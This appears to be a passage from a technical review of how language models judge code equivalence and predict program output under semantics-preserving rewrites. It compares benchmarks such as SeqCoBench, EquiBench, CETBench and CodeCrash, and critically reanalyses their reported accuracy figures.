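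A detector that followed what code does would not need to see `if(false){int t=0;}` in training to handle it, so the code's unfamiliarity does not excuse the failure. CloneGen's detectors recovered only after their training data included junk code and split constants. Xu and colleagues propose a sharper version of the Auto-SPT experiment, in which a detector trains on one rewrite, such as `for` to `while`, and is then tested on `for` to `do-while` at the same places. Success on the new rewrite would mean that the detector had learned something about loops rather than just one more pattern.

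## Asking models whether two programs are equivalent

Xu and colleagues prompted models to judge whether two functions "perform a similar task". Equivalence checking is stricter because the model must judge whether two programs are functionally equivalent. A general-purpose language model can attempt this without training on labelled pairs.

The inequivalent pairs must look at least as alike as the equivalent ones, or a simple text comparison can identify many of the equivalent pairs. Zhu and colleagues sampled 700 clone pairs and 700 non-clone pairs of Java contest programs, with the clones spread evenly over five bands of textual similarity. The non-clones solve different problems, so they rarely look alike. Only 3 of them reached a similarity of 0.6, compared with 280 of the clones, so a tool that just counted matching tokens could find two fifths of the clones with almost no false alarms.

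The two kinds of pair also need equal weight, because a model may favour one answer. Let h be the share of equivalent pairs that a model calls equivalent, and f the share of inequivalent pairs that it calls equivalent. Its balanced accuracy is

(h + 1 − f) / 2

A model that ignores the code has h = f and scores 50%, whichever answer it gives more often. A model with h = 0.9 and f = 0.8 scores 55%, while one with h = 0.5 and f = 0.1 scores 70%. On a test made only of clones, the model with h = 0.9 would score 90% and the other 50%.

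### SeqCoBench: one edit per pair

Maveli and colleagues built SeqCoBench from short Python exercises by applying more than 20 kinds of edit, one at a time. The edits that preserve behaviour rename a variable, insert dead code, swap the two sides of a comparison, or convert between `for` and `while` loops. The benchmark has 14,572 program pairs, and 1,860 of the 4,415 in the test set are equivalent.

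The main score is average precision. Each method ranks all the pairs from most to least likely to be equivalent, and average precision is the sum of the precision at each point in the ranking, weighted by the gain in recall there. A random ranking would score about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the test set.

Eight measures of text overlap, some of them designed to grade machine translation, scored between 48% and 55%. Eight language models released in 2023 and early 2024 (versions of Llama 2, Code Llama and StarCoder2) mostly did worse. Seven scored between 34% and 51%, three of them below the random baseline. The eighth, Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, scored 71%, while the 34-billion version scored 47%. Maveli and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have suited the 13-billion version.

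They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on every kind of edit except one and tested it on the one left out. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the model's confidence in the correct answer. When trained with the method that worked best for equivalent pairs, the model scored between 62 and 96 on unseen edits that preserve behaviour. It scored below 4 on five unseen kinds of edit that break behaviour, but 99 on pairs of unrelated programs. It had apparently learned to treat programs that look alike as equivalent. For instance, training on flipped comparisons did not teach it that flipping an arithmetic operator changes a program's behaviour.

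A slightly newer model did far better. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model from September 2024, on SeqCoBench. The model correctly classified 92.9% of the equivalent pairs and 92.2% of the inequivalent ones. If the evaluation used the whole test set, where unrelated programs make up about two thirds of the inequivalent pairs, the model must have caught at least three quarters of the inequivalent pairs that differ by only a small edit. The finding that language models barely beat text matching therefore holds for the models of 2023 and early 2024, but single edits to short functions have since become a fairly easy test.

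SeqCoBench's labels are also less reliable than those of later benchmarks. Maveli and colleagues did not compile the edited programs, so a rule that edited a program incorrectly could have left a pair with the wrong label.

### EquiBench: equivalent pairs from compilers and contests

Wei and colleagues wanted harder pairs whose labels did not depend on a few tests, so they built their benchmark, EquiBench, using tools that have to preserve a program's behaviour. For each of its six categories, the table shows the highest accuracy among 19 models and the average over all 19. Random guessing gives 50%.

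| Category | How an equivalent pair arises | Best model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code (C) | A compiler analysis removes code that cannot affect the program's state | 76.2%, o4-mini | 49.0% |
| Graphics-processor code (CUDA) | A compiler generates the same calculation with two arrangements of its loops and memory | 63.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.4% |
| Assembly (x86-64) | A superoptimizer finds a shorter or faster version and verifies it | 84.5%, o3-mini | 66.7% |
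| Contest solutions (Python) | Two programmers solve the same problem | 89.0%, o4-mini | 68.6% |
| Contest solutions, renamed | A tool renames the variables | 96.5%, o4-mini | 78.1% |
| Contest solutions, both changes | Two solutions, with variables renamed | 88.5%, o4-mini | 68.5% |

A superoptimizer searches for a better sequence of machine instructions with the same effect as the original. In one pair, a single instruction replaces a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number.

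OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, had the highest overall accuracy, at 82.3%. The next three models were also reasoning models, which learn in training to work through a problem before answering. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from November 2024, scored 65.0%, as did DeepSeek-V3, also an ordinary model. Asking them to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 62.5% and DeepSeek-V3's to 63.3%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

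Most models could match a program to a copy with renamed variables, and renaming the variables of two different solutions barely changed the average (68.5% against 68.6%). The comparison is rough because the two categories contain different programs, but variable names do not seem to be the main obstacle when the prompt also states the problem, as it does for EquiBench's contest pairs.

Several models scored below chance on the dead-code pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) scored 38.5% on 400 pairs. Random guessing would nearly always score between 45% and 55% on that many, so something in the code was leading the model to the wrong answer.

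Models score low on the graphics-processor pairs mostly because they judge heavily rearranged code to be inequivalent even when it does the same thing. GPT-4o rejected 99% of the inequivalent pairs and accepted none of the equivalent ones. For o3-mini, from January 2025, the figures were 90.5% and 27.5%. The inequivalent pairs in this category are easy to reject because they come from different programs.

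Wei and colleagues measured this tendency with Moss, a tool for detecting plagiarised code. As textual similarity rises, accuracy on equivalent pairs rises and accuracy on inequivalent pairs falls. Both trends are statistically significant. In one case, o3-mini correctly classified two programs that multiply a matrix by a vector as equivalent. Wei and colleagues then deleted a call that makes the processor's threads wait for one another, so that some threads could read data before others had written it. o3-mini still classified the pair as equivalent. After a hint that such calls were missing, it gave the right answer with an accurate explanation, so it had the relevant knowledge but had not used it.

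### CETBench: several edits at once

Oza and colleagues' own benchmark, CETBench, appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. It combines edits on Python solutions to programming contests. Each pair starts as one of four kinds:

- two copies of the same correct solution;
- two different correct solutions to the same problem;
- one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem;
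- correct solutions to two different problems.

A program then applies one to five edits, drawn from seven kinds that each have a preserving and a breaking version. For an `if` statement, the preserving edit negates the condition and swaps the two branches, while the breaking edit only negates the condition. For renaming, the preserving edit changes a variable everywhere, while the breaking edit misses one occurrence. Half of the pairs receive only preserving edits. The other half receive at least one breaking edit, often hidden among preserving ones.

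Oza and colleagues ran every edited program on the contest's tests. They kept a preserving edit only if the program still passed, and a breaking edit only if it made the program fail at least one test. They discarded between 0.1% and 5.4% of the attempted preserving edits, depending on the kind of edit, with the highest rate for renaming.

The benchmark has 4,800 pairs of programs, but the programs solve only eight problems, all easy. A model that misjudges one common way of solving a problem will therefore repeat the mistake across many pairs.

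Each cell of the table gives accuracy, in percent, before and after the edits, separated by an arrow. The results are easy to misread because, in the columns for breaking edits, the correct answer changes from "equivalent" before the arrow to "inequivalent" after it. In the other three columns, the correct answer stays the same.

| Model | Identical copies, breaking edits | Identical copies, preserving edits | Two correct solutions, breaking edits | Two correct solutions, preserving edits | Correct and incorrect solution, preserving edits |
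|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (2023) | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 99.5 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (May 2024) | 100.0 → 0.2 | 100.0 → 98.0 | 90.3 → 16.5 | 90.3 → 86.5 | 24.7 → 27.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5 → 81.0 | 100.0 → 97.0 | 72.5 → 77.4 | 73.0 → 71.8 | 66.7 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (September 2024) | 100.0 → 30.5 | 99.0 → 98.0 | 80.7 → 39.7 | 78.7 → 76.9 | 42.9 → 47.6 |
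| GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | 100.0 → 90.5 | 100.0 → 98.5 | 69.8 → 78.4 | 71.8 → 70.7 | 86.6 → 89.8 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 100.0 → 93.0 | 100.0 → 90.5 | 50.4 → 92.6 | 57.1 → 54.8 | 85.2 → 88.2 |

In Qwen's first cell, the model recognised all 200 pairs of identical programs as equivalent, which only requires comparing text. After the breaking edits, it called just 30.5% of the pairs inequivalent, and Mistral called almost none of them inequivalent. Mistral's reported 0.2% cannot be exact, since one pair in 200 is 0.5%, but it also scored between 0.5% and 3.0% on versions of the benchmark made from harder problems. DeepSeek-Coder called almost every pair equivalent, so its scores of 0% and 100% don't measure how well it reads code.

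The newer models are much more sensitive. GPT-5.1 caught 93% of the broken copies. Edits that preserve behavior had little effect on any of the six models' scores. The largest loss in those columns is GPT-5.1's 9.5 points on identical copies.

### A preference for "inequivalent"

The raw scores overstate how often a model noticed that an edit had broken a pair's equivalence. GPT-5.1's score in the third cell rises from 50.4% to 92.6%, but the model had already called 49.6% of these pairs inequivalent before the edits. Those answers were wrong at the time and became right when the edits changed the label. If the model went on rejecting all of those pairs, its answer changed from "equivalent" to "inequivalent" on 43.0% of the pairs, out of the 50.4% where it could change, or 85%. The same calculation gives 69% for GPT-4o, 25% for Qwen and 8% for Mistral, so the ranking stays the same.

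A preference for "inequivalent" also raises the overall average, because only a quarter of the edited pairs are equivalent, compared with half of the unedited ones. A model that always answered "inequivalent" would improve from 50% to 75%, while DeepSeek-Coder, which tends to answer "equivalent", falls to about 25%. Oza and colleagues therefore also report a weighted accuracy that counts equivalent and inequivalent pairs equally. GPT-5.1's overall average rose from 84.7% to 89.5%, but its weighted accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.9%.

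They conclude that simple edits cause a significant drop in performance, which is true of the three small open models. But the weighted accuracy of the three OpenAI models changed by less than a point in either direction. For these models they stress the falling F1 on equivalent pairs, but F1 falls when such pairs become rarer even if the model's error rates stay the same.

GPT-4o showed this preference much more strongly on hard problems, where it rarely accepted programs that were written differently. On unedited pairs from the easiest problems, it accepted 73% of the pairs of correct solutions and rejected 67% of the pairs with an incorrect one. On problems rated 2200, which need advanced algorithms, those figures were about 10% and 95%. Yet its average accuracy on the edited pairs fell only from 86.4% on the easiest problems to 83.1% on the hardest.

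The fairest comparison between models uses the unedited pairs that require some judgement, in which the model must tell two correct solutions from one correct and one incorrect. Balanced accuracy on these pairs is 50% for DeepSeek-Coder, 58% for Mistral, 62% for Qwen, 70% for GPT-4o, 79% for GPT-5-nano and 69% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o, which is 15 months older, and worse than the smaller GPT-5-nano. One possible reason is that OpenAI's interface runs GPT-5-nano with hidden reasoning by default and GPT-5.1 without it. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.1 to 78%.

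### Pairs that differ only on untested inputs

GPT-5.1 classified only 50% to 57% of the unmodified pairs of correct solutions as equivalent. Some of its rejections may be right, because the label "equivalent" means only that both programs pass the contest's tests.

The paper shows several solutions to a problem about choosing pieces from a row of tuna and eel sushi. One solution prints 0 if either kind is missing. Another prints 2 whenever the row has exactly two pieces. On a row of two tuna pieces, the first prints 0 and the second prints 2. Contest inputs always contain both kinds, so both solutions are correct, and CETBench would label the pair equivalent.

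A model can't know about that guarantee, because CETBench leaves the problem statement out of the prompt. It asks whether the programs produce identical outputs "for any input", so the right answer for the two sushi programs is no. EquiBench avoids this difficulty by giving the problem description and limiting the question to valid inputs. Its contest labels can still be wrong if the judges' tests missed a bug, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

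When one program is an edited copy of the other, any difference in behavior has to come from an edit, so untested inputs matter little. GPT-5.1 rejected 9.5% of the copies whose edits preserved behavior, and this is better evidence of a fault than its rejection of nearly half the pairs of correct solutions, which may differ on untested inputs. Running the rejected pairs on unusual inputs would show how much of the model's strictness is justified, though only a proof of equivalence would remove the doubt.

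Models gave bad reasons for many of their rejections. In one pair, both programs compute the fewest and most possible days off in a year of n days with seven-day weeks, and they give the same output for every whole number n. The second program contains two leftover functions that are never called. Mistral described all three functions in that program at length, including the unused ones, and concluded that the programs solve different problems because their logic and structure differ.

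### Pairs in two languages

CETBench also pairs Python solutions with Java or C++ ones. Oza and colleagues report that these pairs are harder for models, and GPT-4o's weighted accuracy on unedited pairs falls from 84.9% for two Python programs to 76.9% for Python and Java.

Most of that drop comes from a change in the mix of pairs. Every model scored about 100% on identical copies, and the cross-language pairs can't include any. Without identical copies, GPT-4o's weighted accuracy is 78% on the Python pairs and 77% on the Python-Java pairs. GPT-5-nano scores 82% and 85%, and GPT-5.1 scores 73% on both.

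The language did affect which answer GPT-4o preferred. It accepted 66% of the correct Python-Java pairs and 73% of the correct Python-only pairs. Among pairs with an incorrect solution, it rejected 76% of the Python-Java pairs and 67% of the Python-only pairs. When two programs looked less alike, it answered "inequivalent" more often, whether or not that was right.

### Reasoning steps, prompts and repeated answers

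With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral caught 39.6% of the breaking edits to pairs of correct solutions in CETBench, up from 16.5% without it, but the reasoning also made it reject 43% of the same pairs before the edits. Oza and colleagues counted how often an edit changed Mistral's answer, and the rates were similar whether or not the edit changed the program's behaviour. After breaking edits, 18.6% of the answers went from "equivalent" to "inequivalent" and 19.6% went the other way. After preserving edits, the figures were 16.3% and 19.1%.

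GPT-4o did worse with reasoning, catching 65.5% of the broken identical copies instead of 81.0%, and 47.6% of the broken pairs of correct solutions instead of 77.4%. Oza and colleagues examined 50 pairs on which reasoning had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In two of them, GPT-4o lost an important detail when it described the programs in English. In the first, a breaking edit had swapped two counters, but GPT-4o described both programs in the same words and declared them equivalent. In the second, one program printed −1 if a total was above a limit and otherwise printed a quotient. The other tested whether the total was at most the limit and had the two branches swapped, which gives the same result. GPT-4o noted that the conditions were opposite but missed that the branches were too.

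Neither a fuller prompt nor more examples fixed this. When Oza and colleagues described all seven kinds of edit in the prompt, with examples, GPT-4o caught 58% of the broken copies, down from 81%. Giving the three small models eight solved examples led them to answer "equivalent" for more than 90% of pairs.

Breaking edits that rename a variable inconsistently were the easiest for GPT-4o, probably because they leave an undefined name, which a reader can spot without following the program's logic. Without these edits, its score on broken pairs of correct solutions dropped from 77.4% to 65.5%.

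The wording of the question also affects the results. In *From Bias To Improved Prompts*, Chen, Jiang and Ahmed (2025) prompted older models to detect clones. Google's PaLM did best, with an F1 of 89.3% on Java and Python pairs and 86.4% on Python pairs. The prompt told models to answer yes if "any part of the two code snippets contains clones". Read literally, that would cover two unrelated contest programs that read their input in the same way. Chen, Jiang and Ahmed sorted the model's mistakes into eight categories and revised the prompt accordingly, which improved F1 by up to 10.81%. Since wording alone can make that much difference, a single prompt gives only a rough measure of a model's ability.

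Random variation explains much less. Zhu and colleagues found that repeated runs changed F1 by less than 0.03, and that the choice of prompt usually affected how consistent the answers were more than temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. On CETBench, Oza and colleagues took the majority of five random answers from each small model. For most pairs all five agreed, and accuracy hardly changed, so asking again does not remove the mistakes.

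### Fine-tuning on edited pairs

Oza and colleagues then trained the three small models on the task, using solutions to 40 other easy problems. The best training set had equal numbers of edited and unedited pairs. Average accuracy on edited test pairs rose from 69.2% to 84.2% for Qwen, from 56.6% to 81.2% for Mistral, and from 23.6% to 84.8% for DeepSeek-Coder. On broken identical copies, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 82.7% for Qwen and from 0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek-Coder. Oza and colleagues describe the trained models as comparable to GPT-4o.

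The trained models did worse on mistakes made by real programmers. When one solution was incorrect and all the edits preserved behaviour, Qwen's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 39.4% after training, and DeepSeek-Coder scored 39.0%. On the unedited pairs that require judgement, the three trained models had balanced accuracy between 62% and 64%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. The models had learned to spot traces of the seven artificial edits far better than they had learned to find bugs.

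Oza and colleagues also tested the trained models, without further training, on harder problems. On edited pairs from problems rated 1200 to 2200, Qwen scored between 76% and 82%, up from between 62% and 68% before training. DeepSeek-Coder scored between 80% and 84%, and Mistral between 73% and 77%. Some of what the models learned evidently carries over to more complicated programs, but always answering "inequivalent" would score 75% on these pairs.

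The evidence of transfer is weaker for pairs whose two programs are in different languages. On edited pairs of Python with Java or C++, the trained models scored between 77% and 81%. Always answering "not equivalent" would score 83%, because inequivalent pairs account for five sixths of the score. On unedited pairs, the models scored between 67% and 76%, compared with 67% for always answering "not equivalent".

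All these tests use the seven kinds of edit the models were trained on, and Oza and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the gains extend to others. SeqCoBench's fine-tuning results give reason to doubt that they do, because training Llama 2 on some breaking edits taught it almost nothing about others. The newest model tested in the three benchmark papers is GPT-5.1, so their scores show only what models could do up to November 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

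## Giving models the same task on rewritten code

A tester can also give a model an ordinary task on a program, such as predicting its output, and then give it the same task on a clone in a fresh session. The correct answer is the same for both programs, so if the model's answers differ, at least one is usually wrong.

### One question, two programs

Output-prediction benchmarks usually show a function and an assertion with a gap to fill:

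```python
def even_stats(xs):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
            count += 1
    return total, count

assert even_stats([1, 2, 4]) == ??
```

The answer is (6, 2). The second version of the question replaces every name with a placeholder:

```python
def f(v1):
    v2 = 0
    v3 = 0
    for v4 in v1:
        if v4 % 2 == 0:
            v2 += v4
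            v3 += 1
    return v2, v3

assert f([1, 2, 4]) == ??
```

The answer is still (6, 2), because the names don't affect what the Python code computes. If the tester had called the function `odd_stats` instead, a model that relied on the name would probably have answered (1, 1), the sum and count of the odd numbers. That answer would suggest that the name had misled the model.

Labels are easy to check in this design because the clone has to agree with the original only on the input in the question, and running both programs shows whether it does. A model is also less likely to guess correctly by chance than in equivalence checking, except where a function returns only true or false.

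*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) applies the same design to finding bugs. The testers rewrite only the programs in which a model has already located the fault, then ask it again without any record of its first answer. Because the model starts with only right answers, random variation can show up only as a loss, so the test needs a control that repeats the unchanged question.

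### When names carry information

Whether a changed answer is a fault depends on the task. If a function that returns `a * 1.2` is named `price_with_tax`, a good summary is that it adds 20% tax to a price. If it is named `f`, a careful reader can say only that it multiplies a number by 1.2. This less specific summary is not a mistake, because only the name showed that the 20% was tax. In output prediction, the name should not matter, because the function turns 10 into 12.0 whatever it is called, and a model that needs the name to predict 12.0 is taking a shortcut.

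In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of task. For summaries, they used Python classes from ClassEval and contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. Four models summarised the code with its original names and again after renaming, and GPT-4o scored each summary from 0 to 100.

On whole classes, all four models scored between 86 and 88 with the original names. After renaming, DeepSeek-V3 lost 11 points, Qwen3-Coder 15, Llama 4 Maverick 20 and GPT-4o 29. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `sweep`. After renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. On the contest solutions, three models lost between 3 and 6 points and Llama 4 gained slightly. Renaming removed little information from those programs, because their variable names have a median length of about two characters,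 compared with eight in ClassEval.

Part of the loss on classes is to be expected even from a model that understands the code. The scoring prompt compares each summary with a reference description, so an accurate summary of the renamed code can lose marks for omitting a purpose that only the original names revealed. But DeepSeek-V3 lost much less than GPT-4o, so some of the purpose must have been recoverable from the code. A person who knows Minesweeper might well recognise it from a grid of hidden cells and counts of neighbouring mines.

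Summaries can also fail in the other direction, by staying the same when the behaviour changes. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, built a framework called EMPICA to measure both. They tested GPT-3.5 and three open models with about 7 billion parameters, all old by now. Each model worked on programs it had written itself, so that unfamiliar code could not explain its errors. Four kinds of edit preserved behaviour and four changed it. For an edit t and n programs, with o the model's output before the edit and o′ its output after,

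Robustness(t) = (1/n) Σ sim(oᵢ, o′ᵢ) and Sensitivity(t) = 1 − Robustness(t),

where sim is a similarity from 0 to 1.

For summaries, the models' robustness to edits that preserved what the code did was about 0.9, and their sensitivity to edits that changed it was about 0.1, so they wrote nearly the same summary either way. For example, Nguyen and colleagues negated both conditions in a function called `isPrime`, which made it return false for every number from 2 upwards. Code Llama still wrote that the function checks whether a number is prime, which matched its unchanged but now misleading name.

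The 0.1 probably exaggerates the problem, though. The similarity measure compares sentence embeddings, and a correct summary of the broken function would share most of its words with a summary of the original. Even a model that detected every edit might not score much higher.

Method name suggestions are harder to grade because a method can have several good names, so a different name isn't necessarily an error. After edits that preserved behaviour, the models suggested exactly the same name for only 62% of the Java methods and 48% of the Python ones. In one case, swapping two parameters changed the suggestion from `isPalindromeAndSumLessThen` to `isSymmetric`, which omits half of what the method does.

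### When only behaviour counts

Le, Pham and colleagues then asked the same four models to think step by step and predict outputs. They kept only the more complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and renamed everything in four ways. The table gives the four models' average accuracy in percent.

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
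| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Strings that look alike | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average, although renaming doesn't change what a program does. Le, Pham and colleagues suggest that familiar names help a model recall programs from its training, but this needs to be tested separately.

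On LiveCodeBench, misleading names lowered scores the least and strings that look alike lowered them the most. The order of the rows doesn't fit a simple explanation based on shortcuts, because models that inferred the answer from names should have been hurt most by misleading ones. Names that look alike make it easy to mix up two variables, which makes the program harder to follow and would slow people down too. The ClassEval differences are also small for a set of 37 programs, where one program changes the score by 2.7 points.

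Comparing models with people helps to separate ordinary difficulty from weaknesses specific to the models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small open models on 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had attempted in an earlier experiment. The strongest model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% on the original code, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading names. The students scored 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0% on the same three versions, so misleading names lowered their scores only slightly more than meaningless ones did.

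Another rewrite, control-flow flattening, cuts a function into numbered blocks and adds a variable that tracks which block runs next. It lowered the model's score by 6.8 points and the students' by 6.3. Flattened code has more steps to follow, so a lower score on it doesn't imply that the model was using a shortcut.

### Comments, hints and junk code

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a wider range of changes to 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 come from CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions written by a language model, and 479 come from LiveCodeBench and cover 85 human-written solutions. Some changes alter the code's structure. Others leave the program's logic alone and add false statements in English, either as comments or as messages that the program prints. Lam and colleagues ran every rewritten program on its input before using it. The table shows the average change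 in accuracy, in percentage points, for 17 models answering without written reasoning.

| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Conditions written in a roundabout way | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Junk code that never affects the result | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All three together | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| False comments about what the code does | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| The same kind of message in print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
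| A false but plausible hint about the result | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Renaming hurt performance more on LiveCodeBench because its functions have meaningful names, while every function in CRUXEval is already called `f`. The models had more trouble with irrelevant text than with awkward code. Rewriting the conditions had little effect, even though that edit requires more careful logic than any other in the table.

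None of these changes affects the output, but they aren't equally fair as tests. Real programs often contain outdated comments, and a programmer reading quickly might believe one. A model asked to simulate the program exactly has no reason to rely on comments, since they don't run.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the accuracy they lost on rewritten code. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 69% to 92%, and its relative loss from the combined structural changes fell from about 20% to 5%. Telling a model to ignore the comments was less effective. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning scored 92.1% on clean code and 70.2% on code with false comments, and the instruction raised the second score only to 82.1%. Without step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised the score by two points.

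Lam and colleagues also reversed the task, asking the models for an input that would produce a given output. On this version, false comments did not hurt performance on average, and they helped slightly when the models answered directly. Several inputs can be correct, and the comments sometimes pointed to an easy one. A stable score on a task with many right answers is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the code.

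### Whether a changed answer reflects a changed program

EMPICA also tests output prediction, and the project's website, *An Empirical Study on Capability of Code Large Language Models*, breaks down the results by edit. On programs from HumanEval, a set of 164 exercises, the predicted output stayed the same after 64% of the edits that preserved behaviour and 53% of those that changed it, averaged over models and languages. The predictions depended only weakly on whether the program's behaviour had changed.

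The clearest evidence comes from renaming variables, which left the predicted output unchanged only about 55% of the time. Renaming therefore changed these models' answers almost as often as a bug did. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the predicted output stayed the same 45% of the time after renaming and 44% of the time after edits that changed the code's behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is weaker than robustness, but their sensitivity score has two flaws in this task. An edit can change a program's general behaviour without changing the tested output. For example, the version of `even_stats` that sums odd numbers gives the same output as the original on [2, 3, 5, 6]. A model that correctly gave the same answer both times would count as insensitive. The score also counts any change in the answer as sensitivity, even from one wrong value to another. Comparing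 each answer with the edited program's real output would fix both problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can predict the correct output without following the program. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had experts read the explanations behind nine models' correct predictions on LiveCodeBench. The experts labelled each explanation three times independently, without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows the share of correct predictions that rested on flawed reasoning.

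| Model | Correct predictions | Of these, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Granite Code (8B) | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| SemCoder (7B) | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

One question is whether the string "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". The function joins the first letters, gets "aa", and returns false. CodeGemma answered false, but explained that the acronym was "an apple". Because the function can return only true or false, a model has a good chance of answering correctly even when its explanation is wrong.

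The experts seem to have judged some of the reasoning leniently. Seven of the models could try again up to five times after hearing that an answer was wrong. In an example that the paper presents as sound reasoning after feedback, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. It first answered 8, then 7, which is correct. But in its second explanation, it wrote that the first range contains 1 and 2, which would make the total 6. So the shares of flawed reasoning may be too low for the models that often needed a second attempt.

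### A 70-point drop that is probably an artefact

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also rewrote the programs in five ways: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons (`0 == n % 2`), swapping the branches of an `if`, turning `for` into `while`, and unrolling a loop by writing its last pass separately after it. Unrolling seemed to hurt the models badly. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 from 100% to 29.6%, and the paper concludes that even the strongest models are fragile.

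After unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether they had started at 33% or at 100%. Real fragility is unlikely to affect such different models so evenly. A simpler explanation is that only about 30% of the programs have a loop that the rule can unroll, and the rest count as failures. The rates are shares of the whole benchmark, and the paper does not explain how it treats programs that a rule cannot change. If this explanation is right, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 solved nearly all the unrolled programs.

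Renaming, which applies to almost any program, raised the scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen2.5-Coder went from 62.6% to 76.6% with random names such as `eAJMfVcq`. Random names are unlikely to make code clearer, so the gain may come from how the variants were scored. Each program could have two renamed variants, and if a model needed to get only one of them right, it would score higher without being any better.

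### CRUXEval with one thing changed at a time

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on variants of CRUXEval. One variant restructures the code by swapping operands, swapping branches, converting loops and inserting dead code. Another replaces the names with common ones from 50 popular Python projects. They also tested the original code on new inputs and separately tried a longer prompt that told the model to track types and watch for errors. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns cover the 684 programs that had ten new inputs each.

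| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured | New inputs | Original, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 62.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed. GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points after either kind of rewriting, but it lost just as much when the code and inputs were the original ones and only the prompt was different (last column). It seems to usually score between 76% and 80% on these functions, and it reaches 99% only when the question has exactly its published form. Spiess and colleagues describe the drop as sensitivity to surface changes in the code, but the pattern fits recall of the benchmark better.

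The results of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska support the same conclusion. With their own prompt and repeated attempts, GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original CRUXEval functions and 87.0% on renamed ones, while Gemini 3, which was stable in the table above, fell from 76.8% to 66.2%. Each study therefore found one of the two models fragile under renaming and the other stable, but the fragile model differed between the studies, so a single test of this kind can't support a ranking of models by robustness.

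Spiess and colleagues also counted the programs for which a model was right on every input. Gemini 3 Pro was right on every input for 97.2% of programs, GPT-5 Nano for 82.8% and GPT-5.2 for 56.1%. GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in particular programs. Its average accuracy was about 80%, and if its errors had been spread randomly across programs, it would have been right on every input for only about one program in ten.

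### Do the effects shrink in reasoning models?

Most of the effect of structural rewriting disappears in reasoning models. Lam and colleagues tested three, running o3-mini at two levels of effort. The table shows percent accuracy on the original LiveCodeBench questions and the change in percentage points after each kind of rewrite.

| Model | Original | All structural changes | False comments | False hint |
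|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 |

The combined structural changes lowered ordinary models' scores on these questions by 15.5 points and the reasoning models' scores by about one point at most. However, the reasoning models wrote more reasoning for the restructured programs. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,618 tokens, compared with 906 for the originals.

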